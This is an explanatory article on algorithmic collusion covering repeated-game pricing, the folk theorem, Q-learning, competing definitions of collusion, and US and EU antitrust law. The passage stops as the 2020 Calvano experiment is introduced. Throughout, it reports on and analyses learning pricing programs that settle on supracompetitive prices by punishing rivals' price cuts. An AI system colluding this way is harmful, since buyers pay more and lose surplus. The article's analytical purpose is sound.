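# Algorithmic collusion: how learning algorithms come to charge high prices in repeated games without an agreement

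## Repeated pricing games and learning algorithms

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs that learn separately, without communicating or being instructed to cooperate, settle on prices that earn their owners more than competition would. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements among competitors. These programs make no such agreements, which troubles lawyers. Software was already setting many prices by then. The paper cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

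Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in simulated markets, and the programs regularly came to charge prices well above the competitive level. Economists have since debated whether the programs learned to punish one another's price cuts or failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. The debate draws on the economics of repeated games and on Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. A market with two sellers and two prices can illustrate both.

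### One round of pricing

Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, both firms set their prices simultaneously, buyers choose one product or neither, and each firm collects its profit. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) allow each firm only two prices, 1.4729 and 1.9250, to analyse the algorithm that Calvano and colleagues had studied with fifteen. When both firms charge the lower price, neither could earn more by changing its price alone, even if it could choose any other price. The higher price maximises their combined profit. Demand follows the standard logit model, in which a firm's share of buyers falls smoothly as its price rises relative to the rival's price and the option of buying nothing. Each firm's profit per round is then as follows.

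| | Rival charges high (1.9250) | Rival charges low (1.4729) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Firm charges low | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

If the rival charges the high price, a firm earns 0.3375 by matching it and 0.3679 by undercutting it, since the extra customers more than make up for the thinner margin. If the rival charges the low price, the firm earns 0.2229 by matching it and 0.1180 by charging the high price, because most of the customers go to the rival. The low price earns more in both cases, so a firm does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both firms charging the low price is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

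Economists call a single round like this the stage game, and its Nash equilibrium price is the competitive benchmark. Any price above the benchmark is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Both firms still earn a profit at the benchmark. Their products are imperfect substitutes, so each firm can charge above cost and keep some customers who prefer its product.

Yet each firm earns 51 per cent more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, and label the high price "cooperate" and the low price "defect". The high-high outcome is Pareto-superior to low-low, meaning that it leaves no player worse off and at least one better off, but the players here are only the sellers. Buyers pay 31 per cent more per unit at the high price, and by the same demand formula, the number who buy anything falls from about 94 in 100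 potential buyers to about 73. Consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by roughly 0.39 a round, which is more than the 0.23 rise in the firms' joint profit.

### Repetition, and the threats it makes possible

A firm that will meet the same rival tomorrow has a reason to hesitate before undercutting it today. The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that the firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods ahead gets the weight δ², and so on, so a steady profit of x per period forever is worth x/(1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.95, which Calvano and colleagues and den Boer and colleagues both use, a profit of 0.3375 per period is worth 6.75 and a profit of 0.2229 per period is worth about 4.46.

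One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *Algorithmic Cooperation* to put people and algorithms into the same game, since people in a laboratory can't play forever but can play until a random draw ends the match.

High prices can be sustained in equilibrium only if the game has no known last round. If both sellers knew that round 100 was the last, neither could be punished later for undercutting in that round, so both would charge low prices. Nothing that happened in round 99 could then change round 100, so both would charge low prices in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, treat this as the classic case of a finite game with far fewer equilibria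 than its infinite counterpart, though they acknowledge that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the end is far off.

Without a known end, sellers can threaten each other. The bluntest threat is the grim trigger: charge high until anyone charges low, then charge low for ever. Against a rival that plays this way, a seller compares two streams of profit. Staying high earns 0.3375 in every round. Cutting earns 0.3679 once and 0.2229 in every round after that. Staying is at least as good when

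0.3375/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.3679 + δ × 0.2229/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3679 − 0.2229) = 0.0304/0.1450 ≈ 0.21.

The numerator is the one-off gain from the cut, which is small next to the profit lost to the punishment, so only a very impatient seller would cut. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers are charging low for ever, each is making its best reply to the other and neither could gain by ending the punishment alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect when no player could gain by deviating alone after any possible history of play, including histories that the equilibrium would never produce.

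Grim trigger has an obvious weakness: a single low price, charged by accident, ruins the market for both sellers permanently. Win-stay lose-shift recovers from accidents. A seller who follows it charges high after any round in which the two sellers chose the same price, and low after any round in which they chose different ones. Let both follow it, and let one of them cut. Prices have now differed, so in the next round both charge low. Those prices match, so in the round after that both charge high again. The punishment lasts exactly one round, and the comparison needs only two: 0.3375 + δ × 0.3375 for staying against 0.3679 + δ × 0.2229 for cutting. Staying is at least as good when

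δ ≥ (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.0304/0.1146 ≈ 0.27.

The threshold is higher because a milder punishment deters only more patient sellers. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the same condition in general form and show that the rule is subgame perfect when the condition holds.

Tit-for-tat, probably the best-known rule for this game, does not provide a credible deterrent to price cuts. A seller who follows it copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. After one cut, two such sellers take turns undercutting each other, each earning 0.3679 in one round and 0.1180 in the next. With these payoffs, alternating is worse than earning a steady 0.3375 for any discount factor δ above (0.3679 − 0.3375)/(0.3375 − 0.1180) ≈ 0.14. The prospect of alternation deters sellers this patient from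 making a single cut, but it also makes them prefer to forgive a rival's cut, since retaliating would start the same alternation.

All these thresholds slightly understate how patient sellers must be to sustain high prices, because a game with two prices limits how a seller can undercut its rival. Cutting the price from 1.9250 to 1.4729 wins customers but gives up half the margin. A seller free to choose any price would cut to about 1.66 and, by the demand formula, earn a profit of about 0.41 instead of 0.37. This more than doubles the one-off gain from undercutting and leaves the punishment unchanged, so the minimum discount factor under grim trigger rises to roughly 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.40 for their fifteen-price version.

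A discount factor of 0.95 is well above that threshold. Real sellers who reprice often would exceed it by more, since an interest rate of 5 per cent a year corresponds to a daily δ of about 0.9999. Impatience is therefore unlikely to keep such sellers at competitive prices.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift support two of the many equilibria of a repeated game. The general result is the folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average profits that the stage game can generate arises in some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player earns more than the lowest profit the others could force on it.

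In the two-price game, the worst a rival can do is charge the low price for ever, and a seller can still earn 0.2229 a round. Every feasible pair of profits above that figure therefore qualifies under the theorem. This includes the profits from high prices in every round, as well as unequal splits. For example, if the sellers repeat a cycle in which both charge high for three rounds and only one charges low in the fourth, the one that charges low averages about 0.345 a round and the other about 0.283. With a finer set of prices, some of them below the competitive benchmark, a rival can do more damage, so some outcomes in which the sellers earn less than under competition also qualify.

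Different versions of the theorem use different punishments. James Friedman used the simplest one, in which everyone reverts to the stage-game equilibrium for good after any deviation. Grim trigger is an example. This punishment supports any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin built on his work and showed that two players who discount the future can also credibly use harsher punishments, as long as these last a limited number of rounds and cooperation then resumes.

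The competitive outcome is also an equilibrium at any δ, because the best reply to a rival that will charge the low price in every round, whatever happens, is to do the same. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half. At exactly one half, permanent defection is still an equilibrium, but there are many others.

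The folk theorem establishes that equilibria exist, but not which one two sellers will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Managers could agree on one by talking, but cartel law forbids this. Programs that begin with no knowledge of the market can reach an equilibrium only through the process that adjusts their prices. Bertrand and colleagues therefore argue that it is not enough to ask whether algorithms converge to some equilibrium, because the equilibria differ greatly in how much the players cooperate, and the algorithm's learning dynamics determine which one results.

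### Q-learning

Most of this research uses Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. Outsiders know little about the software that firms actually use. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because computer scientists use it widely, a few parameters with clear economic meanings describe it completely, and it shares its architecture with more sophisticated programs, including those that mastered Go and chess.

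The method requires a list of situations, called states, and a list of actions. In the two-price game, an action is a price, and the state is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. The program keeps a table with a row for each of the four possible states and a column for each of the two actions, which makes eight entries. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. To pick a price, the program looks up the row for the current state and takes the action with the larger entry.

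A complete table therefore amounts to a strategy that sets a price for each of the four states. There are 16 such strategies and 256 ways to pair them. Den Boer and colleagues checked every pair and found at most three equilibria: both sellers always charging the low price, both playing grim trigger, or both playing win-stay lose-shift. With fifteen prices, nobody can check every pair, because the number of pairs has 530 digits.

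After each round the program revises one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × (best entry in the row for s′)].

Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the resulting state. The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to π plus the discounted value of s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the new estimate gets relative to the old one.

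Suppose that both sellers charged high last time, and that the entry for charging high again stands at 4.0. The program charges high, the rival does the same, and the profit is 0.3375. The new state is high-high once more, and the best entry in that row is 4.0. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 the new entry is

0.85 × 4.0 + 0.15 × (0.3375 + 0.95 × 4.0) = 3.4 + 0.15 × 4.1375 ≈ 4.02.

If both sellers kept charging the high price forever, the correct value would be 6.75. One update has covered less than one per cent of the distance, and the entry would need about 92 such updates to get halfway. The other seven entries have not changed. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that the method matters in practice, partly because it is slow. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in 2026, they conclude that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant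 to the firm's objective.

Punishment affects the table through the last term of the formula. A seller who cuts its price in the high-high state earns 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, which by itself raises the entry for the low price. But the cut also leads to a state in which the two prices differed. If the rival responds to such rounds by charging the low price, the entries in that state's row come to reflect this. At δ = 0.95, the best entry in that row need be only 0.032 lower than the best entry in the high-high row to cancel the extra profit from the cut. The program stores only eight numbers, with no separate representation of a threat or an agreement. Win-stay lose-shift is one pattern of which number is larger in each row.

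Calvano et al. and den Boer et al. both start each entry in the table at the discounted profit that its price would earn against a rival who always prices at random. In the two-price game, this is about 5.9 for the low price and 4.6 for the high price in every row. Both programs therefore start with "always low" as their apparent best strategy and have to learn any cooperation from there.

Even if they always took the larger entry, the sellers would eventually leave the low price. While both charge low, the low-price entry for that state sinks towards 4.46, the value of earning 0.2229 a round for ever, and once it falls below the high-price entry the program tries the high price. Bertrand and colleagues prove that two sellers sharing one table can move from "always low" to win-stay lose-shift in this way, without any random choices, if the starting entries lie in a suitably optimistic range.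 From other starting points, a program that only ever takes the larger entry may never try an action whose value it has underestimated. Q-learning therefore normally includes exploration, which means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn its value. In the common scheme, called ε-greedy, the program picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues start with purely random pricing and let ε decline as e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds and β is a very small number. At the setting they study most closely, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, ε takes about 173,000 rounds to halve. They need a slow decline because fifteen prices produce 225 states and 3,375 table entries, and the program has to visit each entry many times.

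Exploration costs the seller money, since many of the random prices are bad. These prices also add noise to the data from which the rival's program learns how the seller responds.

### When the rival is learning too

The method is proven to work for a lone decision-maker in a stationary Markov decision process, where the next state and the profit depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. If the program keeps trying every action in every state, and the weight on new information shrinks in a suitable way, its table converges to the true values and it learns the best available strategy.

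A rival with a fixed rule fits this description, as long as the rule uses no history beyond what the state records. The rival is then part of the environment, like the demand curve. As *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes, single-agent algorithms suffice against opponents who are not learning. But the true values of the two prices depend heavily on which rule the rival follows. The table below gives these values for the state in which both sellers have just charged the high price, assuming δ = 0.95, a rival that never explores, and a seller who prices optimally in later rounds.

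| Rival's fixed rule | Value of charging high again | Value of cutting to low |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 4.35 | 4.46 |
| Always high | 7.33 | 7.36 |
| Grim trigger | 6.75 | 4.60 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 6.75 | 6.67 |

The correct value for the same table entry is 4.35 against one rival and 7.33 against another. The better price also depends on the rival, since cutting is right against one that never reacts, whether its price is low or high, but wrong against one that retaliates. The margin in the last row is only about one per cent, so a modest error in either estimate is enough to change the choice.

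If the rival also learns, its pricing rule changes as its own table fills up, so the profits that the first program recorded 10,000 rounds ago reflect a rule the rival no longer uses. This problem is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same, only because the other agents have updated their policies. Both sellers face this problem, and each one's learning helps change the rival behavior it is trying to learn.

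The convergence theorem assumes stationarity, so it does not guarantee that two Q-learners in one market will converge, but it does not rule this out either. Programs that ignore the problem and treat their rivals as part of the environment may never converge, but they often perform satisfactorily in practice, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory. Calvano and colleagues similarly say of pricing that nothing guarantees in advance that several Q-learners will converge, or that they will have found an equilibrium if they do, so one has to run them and check afterwards. Calvano and colleagues do this by holding the rival's final strategy fixed, computing the best reply to it, and comparing that reply with what the program actually does.

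Some guarantees still hold near an equilibrium. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) study strict equilibria, in which any seller who deviates alone earns less. If the sellers' tables start close enough to the values for such an equilibrium, and the learning steps are small enough, the programs will with high probability keep to its strategies. This does little to narrow down the outcome, because patient sellers with a long enough finite memory have strict equilibria close to practically every profit combination that the folk theorem allows. Learning could therefore settle on nearly any of those combinations.

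Exploration also changes what a program should learn. A rival who often prices at random will sometimes punish a seller who kept its price high and sometimes reward one who cut it. Both errors weaken the incentive to keep prices high. den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at δ = 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium only while the exploration rate is below about 0.52, and win-stay lose-shift only while it is below about 0.29. "Always low" is an equilibrium at any rate. In their main two-price simulation, where β is 10⁻⁴, exploration falls below the threshold for grim trigger in round 6,633 and for win-stay lose-shift in round 12,308. Before round 6,633 the programs have no high-price equilibrium to find, so they enter the later rounds with tables built up while charging the low price was the right choice.

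## What counts as algorithmic collusion, and how it differs from human tacit collusion

Two programs may both charge 1.9250 round after round because each has learned that the other will retaliate against a price cut, or because neither has learned that a cut would raise its profit. Researchers disagree about whether to call both cases collusion, and the answer affects which experiments count as evidence and what a court could prohibit.

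### Two definitions

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) defines algorithmic collusion as supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to do so. The definition applies regardless of how the algorithms keep the price up.

Economists who study cartels usually don't count high prices alone as collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that if firms lobbied a government into setting a minimum price above the competitive level, prices would be supracompetitive without any firm colluding. He therefore defines collusion as the use of a particular kind of strategy, a reward-punishment scheme, in which each firm keeps its price high as long as its rivals do and lowers it if a rival cuts its price. Harrington compares such a scheme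 to a contract that no court enforces. The punishment must be credible and severe enough to make price cuts unprofitable.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, apply this strategy-based definition to algorithms. They call collusion genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious when the algorithms are missing a chance to earn more.

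An argument for the outcome definition is that buyers pay the same high price whether sellers fear retaliation for undercutting or have failed to notice that undercutting would be profitable.

The main argument for the strategy definition is about how long the high prices will last. Suppose two sellers are stuck at the high price by mistake, and one of them installs better software. The new program learns that it can earn 0.3679 a round instead of 0.3375 by charging the low price while its rival stays high, so it cuts its price. The rival's profit drops to 0.1180 until it cuts too, and then both sellers charge the low price. Against a grim-trigger seller, the better program learns that it would lose more from a cut than it would gain, so it keeps its price high.

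This argument assumes that firms want to correct the mistake. If both upgrade, each earns 0.2229 a round, a third less than before. A firm that foresees this may prefer to keep its mediocre program. Its managers would then hold back for fear of the rival's reaction, much as in genuine collusion, but they would be making a decision about software rather than prices.

Both definitions are hard to apply outside the laboratory. The outcome definition requires the competitive benchmark, which is calculated from costs and demand. Bichler and colleagues note that these are typically unavailable in empirical studies. The strategy definition requires knowing how each seller would respond to a price cut that may never happen. In a simulation, the researcher can find out both the benchmark and the sellers' responses.

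### Five cases

The definitions agree about some arrangements and part over others.

| Arrangement | Outcome definition | Strategy definition |
|---|---|---|
| Two memoryless sellers stuck at the high price | Collusion | Not collusion |
| Two sellers that have learned grim trigger | Collusion | Collusion |
| One seller copies its rival's last price; the rival learns to charge high | Collusion, if one learner is enough | Unclear: only one seller punishes |
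| Two sellers that punish price rises as well as cuts | Collusion | Collusion |
| One vendor's program sets both firms' prices to maximise joint profit | Not collusion between independent algorithms | Not collusion between the programs |

A memoryless seller is a program whose price cannot depend on past prices. In the two-price market, its table needs only two entries, one for each price. Suppose two such sellers each last tried the low price when the other was also charging it. Each table then holds estimated earnings of 0.2229 a round for the low price and 0.3375 for the high price, so both sellers keep charging the high price. If one seller cut its price now, it would earn 0.3679, and the other could not punish it. The price stays high only because the estimate for the low price is out of date. Economists still disagree about how many simulated sellers are in this position.

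If two sellers both use grim-trigger strategies, each would lose by cutting its price, and it would be in each seller's interest to carry out its threat if the other cut. They may still count as colluding under one definition but not another if engineers wrote the grim trigger into the code. Harrington's definition covers both hand-written and learned strategies, while Bichler and colleagues exclude outcomes that someone programmed.

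Suppose one program plays tit-for-tat as a fixed rule while its rival learns freely. The rival learns that the program matches every price cut a round later, so its best reply is to charge the high price in every round, provided δ is above about 0.21. Since the rival charges the high price regardless, the program could earn 0.3679 by undercutting it in every round, and only its fixed rule prevents this. Harrington describes collusion as the common adoption of a scheme, and here only one firm has adopted one. OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background paper for competition authorities, reports research on a similar effect, in which firms stop undercutting because they know that a rival's program will match any cut instantly. The paper describes this as softer competition without collusion.

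Some programs lower their prices when a rival raises its price, just as they do when it cuts its price, although a seller has no obvious reason to deter a rival's increase. Calvano and colleagues still classify this as genuine collusion, since even the standard grim trigger strategy punishes increases, but they find it puzzling that programs learn to do this by trial and error. If a program lowers its price after any unfamiliar move, an examiner who tests only price cuts will mistake this general reaction for a specific response to cuts. The general reaction can still deter cuts if it makes them unprofitable.

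When two firms buy their prices from one vendor, the vendor's program may aim to maximise their combined profit. That profit is 0.675 a round if both charge the high price, 0.486 if only one does and 0.446 if neither does, so the program picks the high price for both. It has no rival to learn about and needs no threats, so the arrangement fits neither definition of algorithmic collusion, although it resembles a traditional cartel more closely than any other case in the table does. Threats become relevant only if a client can override the recommended price. If the vendor instead runs a separate program for each client, and each program pursues only that client's profit, whether they are colluding again depends on whether they have learned to punish each other.

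Outsiders may be able to tell from prices whether firms agreed to use a shared program. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* summarises Harrington's test for this. If there is an agreement, the program's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should on average charge more than non-adopters.

### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and parallel pricing

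Lawyers and economists distinguished explicit from tacit collusion long before firms automated their pricing. In both, competitors keep prices high through a scheme that rewards cooperation and punishes price cuts. In explicit collusion, they communicate and assure one another that they will keep prices up. In tacit collusion, they arrive at the scheme by watching each other's prices. American courts often call tacit collusion "conscious parallelism."

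Prices can also move together when nobody is colluding. If the wholesale price of petrol rises, every station in town will probably charge more the next day, and each would have done so whatever the others did. Tacit collusion can look the same. Harrington describes two firms that regularly match each other's price increases. Their costs may be rising together, or one firm may be raising its price to invite the other to collude, with the understanding that it will go back to the old price if the other does not follow.

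Petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, show that tacit collusion can keep prices high without breaking the law. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes a case in which plaintiffs accused four of the island's nine stations of fixing prices that averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The plaintiffs had no evidence of an express agreement. The court explained that each station could easily monitor the others' posted prices and respond to them, so a station that raised its price ran little risk. The judges agreed that the stations should not have to stop posting their prices.

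Learning algorithms could in principle reach such an outcome with even less contact between their owners. The OECD calls this autonomous tacit collusion and distinguishes it from two other uses of software: enforcing an explicit cartel, and setting competitors' prices through a common vendor. In 2023, the OECD secretariat knew of no cases of autonomous tacit collusion.

### What counts as an agreement

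Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts ask whether there was an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as "a meeting of minds" or "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Taken literally, these phrases also fit tacit collusion, because two station owners who each expect the other to follow a price increase knowingly share a common scheme.

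Courts nevertheless treat tacit collusion as lawful. Harrington explains that American law prohibits certain processes by which firms come to collude, but not the state of collusion itself. In practice, plaintiffs almost always need evidence that the firms communicated, though the communication need not involve promises. Sethi cites a private dinner for estate agents in Washington, D.C., where the host said he planned to raise his commission from six to seven per cent and did not care what the others did. Several guests then raised theirs. Because only competitors heard the announcement, it was of no use to customers, and a court could prohibit such announcements without interfering with ordinary pricing.

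Courts insist on something of this kind because of two difficulties, remedy and proof. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Proof is difficult because collusion consists of strategies. A court cannot look inside managers' heads to see what they would have done if a rival had cut its price, but it can at least observe communication.

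Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", which Brambilla (2025) distinguishes in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*. An agreement requires a concurrence of wills, meaning that the firms have reached consensus on a plan. In a 1972 case against Imperial Chemical Industries, the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. In *Suiker Unie*, a case about sugar producers, the court added that the firms need not have worked out an actual plan, but they must have had direct or indirect contact with the aim of influencing a competitor's conduct or disclosing their own intentions.

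Prices raised by independent learning algorithms may not count as illegal collusion under either American or European law. Harrington imagines two managers who each install a learning program without knowing that the other has done so or understanding how the software works. Profits dip at first while the programs experiment, then prices and profits rise. The managers have exchanged no messages and made no promises, so Harrington concludes that American law does not prohibit the result. It may also fall outside European law, because the managers had no contact of the traditional kind and did not knowingly cooperate.

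Brambilla accepts that such conduct falls outside Article 101 as courts now read it, but argues that they should read it more broadly, in line with its purpose of protecting competition and consumers. On a broader reading, programs that monitor each other's prices might count as being in indirect contact. But petrol station owners also monitor each other's prices, so treating monitoring as contact would turn ordinary tacit collusion into a concerted practice. Brambilla also suggests that a program's discovery that high prices are optimal might take the place of knowledge, but concedes that this is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "knowingly".

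### How programs differ from people

Tacit collusion between people requires a shared understanding. A firm that raises its price alone loses customers, so it must expect its rivals to follow and to keep matching it. Harrington includes this mutual understanding in his account of collusion among firms. A Q-learning program has no such expectation, yet the estimates stored by two programs can lead them to play grim-trigger strategies, in which each keeps its price high until the other cuts, then punishes the cut permanently. For software, Harrington requires only that all the programs have a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. The managers need not intend this, since they set the programs to seek profit and may never find out how the programs obtained it.

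It is harder to explain how programs that cannot talk would settle on one equilibrium among many. The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis objected early on that coordinating without communication is the hard part of collusion, and Ulrich Schwalbe was similarly sceptical in 2018. According to the OECD, economists at first thought algorithms were unlikely to collude without explicit communication, and unlikely to do so in changing real-world markets even if it was possible in principle. Klein's *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020) describes a sizeable group of sceptics who thought algorithmic collusion was nothing to worry about.

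The two-price market supports the objection. Suppose one seller plays grim trigger and the other plays win-stay lose-shift. Both strategies can support high prices, and both sellers charge the high price until one charges the low price by accident. The grim-trigger seller then charges the low price forever. The other alternates between the low price and attempts to restore the high one, and earns an average of about 0.17 a round, less than the 0.2229 it would earn under competition. This happens because the two strategies respond differently to the mistake, which members of a cartel can avoid by discussing in advance what to do after one.

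Learning programs rely on repetition instead. When a strategy does badly against the rival's current strategy, the program lowers its value in the table, and over many rounds the two programs may drift towards strategies that fit together. The 2020 simulations by Calvano and colleagues showed that this can happen without any communication, so the objection does not rule out algorithmic collusion. Whether real programs have enough time in a sufficiently stable market remains open. In those simulations, exploration took about 173,000 rounds to halve, which would be four months for a seller who changes its price every minute and more than 470 years for one who changes it daily.

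Faster repricing helps in this respect, although a price that lasts only a minute may attract no customers, so the program may learn little from it. Speed also reduces the reward for cheating. Station owners used to drive around to read their rivals' signs, whereas a program can detect a cut and match it within milliseconds, before many customers have noticed. This changes little in the two-price market, because a seller that undercuts for a full round already loses more from the punishment that follows than it gains. Speed matters more where a seller could otherwise offer discounts for weeks before anyone found out.

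Programs also stick to a rule more reliably than people do. A manager who has threatened a price war may reconsider when starting one would cost money, and employees may undercut a cartel for reasons of their own. Tit-for-tat is not a credible threat between sellers who are free to forgive, but a program that can only play tit-for-tat will retaliate anyway.

Commitment can raise prices even without a threat. Suppose sellers can choose any price, and one fixes its price permanently at 1.60. Under the demand formula, the rival's best reply is about 1.53, which is also above the competitive benchmark of 1.4729. The committed seller earns about 0.237 a round and the rival about 0.278, both more than under competition. If the first seller could still change its price, it would cut it to about 1.50. Learning programs are less able to commit than fixed ones, because losses in a price war change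 their estimates and may lead them to abandon it.

A software company can also train two copies of a program against each other in a simulated market and then sell them to competitors, whose strategies would match from the first day. This would answer Kühn and Tadelis's objection without any contact between the buyers, whereas managers of rival firms could not rehearse a pricing strategy together without creating evidence of a cartel. But the collusion might not last in a real market. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion broke down when programs were used outside the environment they had trained in.

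Finally, an outsider can examine a program's strategy more easily than a person's. Harrington, in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, argues that legal doctrine developed around the difficulty of knowing a person's strategy, whereas a pricing program's strategy is written in its code. An expert can read the code, or enter hypothetical prices and observe the response. If a Q-learning program has fifteen prices and a memory of one round, an expert can find its whole strategy by stopping the learning and entering all 225 possible pairs of previous prices.

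Neural networks have far more possible inputs, and an examiner can learn little from their code. But an examiner who cannot explain why a network chose a price can still run a copy of it, cut the rival's price and see what the copy does. Brambilla therefore goes too far in concluding that the networks' opacity makes it impossible to know whether a high price results from lawful parallel conduct or from collusion.

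### Whether existing law already reaches learning programs

Harrington's 2019 article used the possibility of such tests to argue for a new rule prohibiting certain pricing algorithms. Sethi argues that American courts do not need one. On this account, they tolerate human tacit collusion because they cannot prove it reliably or order a sensible remedy, and neither problem applies to software. To prove collusion, experts could force a price cut in a simulated market and check whether the program punishes it. A court could then order the firm to retrain the program with a shorter memory or with a penalty for collusion in its objective. Judges would not have to set prices, and firms could keep programs that merely respond to demand.

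Sethi therefore classifies using a collusive program as a "tacit agreement". Courts already recognise tacit agreements when firms coordinate through avoidable conduct that does nothing for customers, such as the announcement at the estate agents' dinner.

The standard reply to this argument predates it. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". On this view, if Bob may lawfully watch public prices and anticipate a rival's reaction, a program may too. The legal scholar Michal Gal has also argued that the law should not treat algorithms differently when they simply mimic lawful human conduct, and that an agreement requires a meeting of minds. Sethi answers that courts permitted Bob's conduct because they could not examine his reasoning, and that they have no reason to extend the same permission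 to a program they can test.

That is a good answer to Ohlhausen, but the proposed tests have gaps. A test for punishment detects only genuine collusion, so it would not flag two memoryless sellers stuck at the high price. Shortening a program's memory could create that same situation, since Calvano and colleagues find that memoryless programs can also settle on high prices, depending on how they explore.

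Sethi's test for hand-written rules has the opposite fault, because it can mistake competition for collusion. It checks whether the code makes a firm's price depend on a rival's, since competitive firms are supposed to take the market price as given. They do so when products are identical and the market is perfectly competitive. But in the market described earlier, where products differ, a seller who maximizes only its current-round profit would charge about 1.66 against a rival at 1.9250 and 1.4729 against a rival at 1.4729. Its price depends on its rival's even though it is competing. A usable test would have to establish that a firm's response to a rival's price cut goes beyond this best reply and makes the cut unprofitable.

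Sethi and Harrington disagree about whether coordination between pricing programs counts as an "agreement" under antitrust law. An expert who tests two programs can show that each punishes price cuts, but not that their owners agreed to anything. Sethi argues that this does not matter because an agreement in antitrust law is any coordination that harms buyers without a good excuse and that courts can practicably stop. Harrington argues that legality depends on how firms came to coordinate, so two managers who bought software separately did nothing the law prohibits. Recent case law supports Harrington's narrower view. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among competing hotels that subscribed to the same price-recommendation service, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Unlike those hotels, firms whose algorithms learn independently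 may not even share a supplier.

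## Simulated markets of Q-learning sellers

Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak's pioneering study of Q-learning firms, *Q-Learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (2008), looked only at outcomes, although a simulation also lets researchers examine the sellers' strategies directly. Its programs chose quantities instead of prices. In a Cournot market, the price falls as total output rises. If the price equals 1 minus total output and production costs nothing, each of two firms produces 1/3 in the one-round equilibrium, whereas producing 1/4 each would maximise their joint profit. Cutting output below the equilibrium level therefore has the same effect as charging a supracompetitive price.

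Waltman and Kaymak varied the number of firms, the learning rate, the discount factor and the programs' memory of past quantities. *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025) reports that average profits ended up between the competitive and monopoly levels in every setting. But the programs cut output most when they had no memory and valued only the current round. A firm without memory cannot punish a rival for expanding, and a firm with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to future punishment, so something other than threats must have held output down. The programs had probably failed to learn that producing more would raise their profits. The same failure could also explain the low output of programs that had memory and valued future profits, even though punishment was possible for them.

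### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues designed their experiment to examine strategies as well as prices. Their market has the same costs and demand as the two-price example, but each seller chooses among fifteen evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, slightly below the competitive benchmark of 1.4729 to slightly above the monopoly price of 1.9250. Both sellers remember one round and use a discount factor of 0.95.

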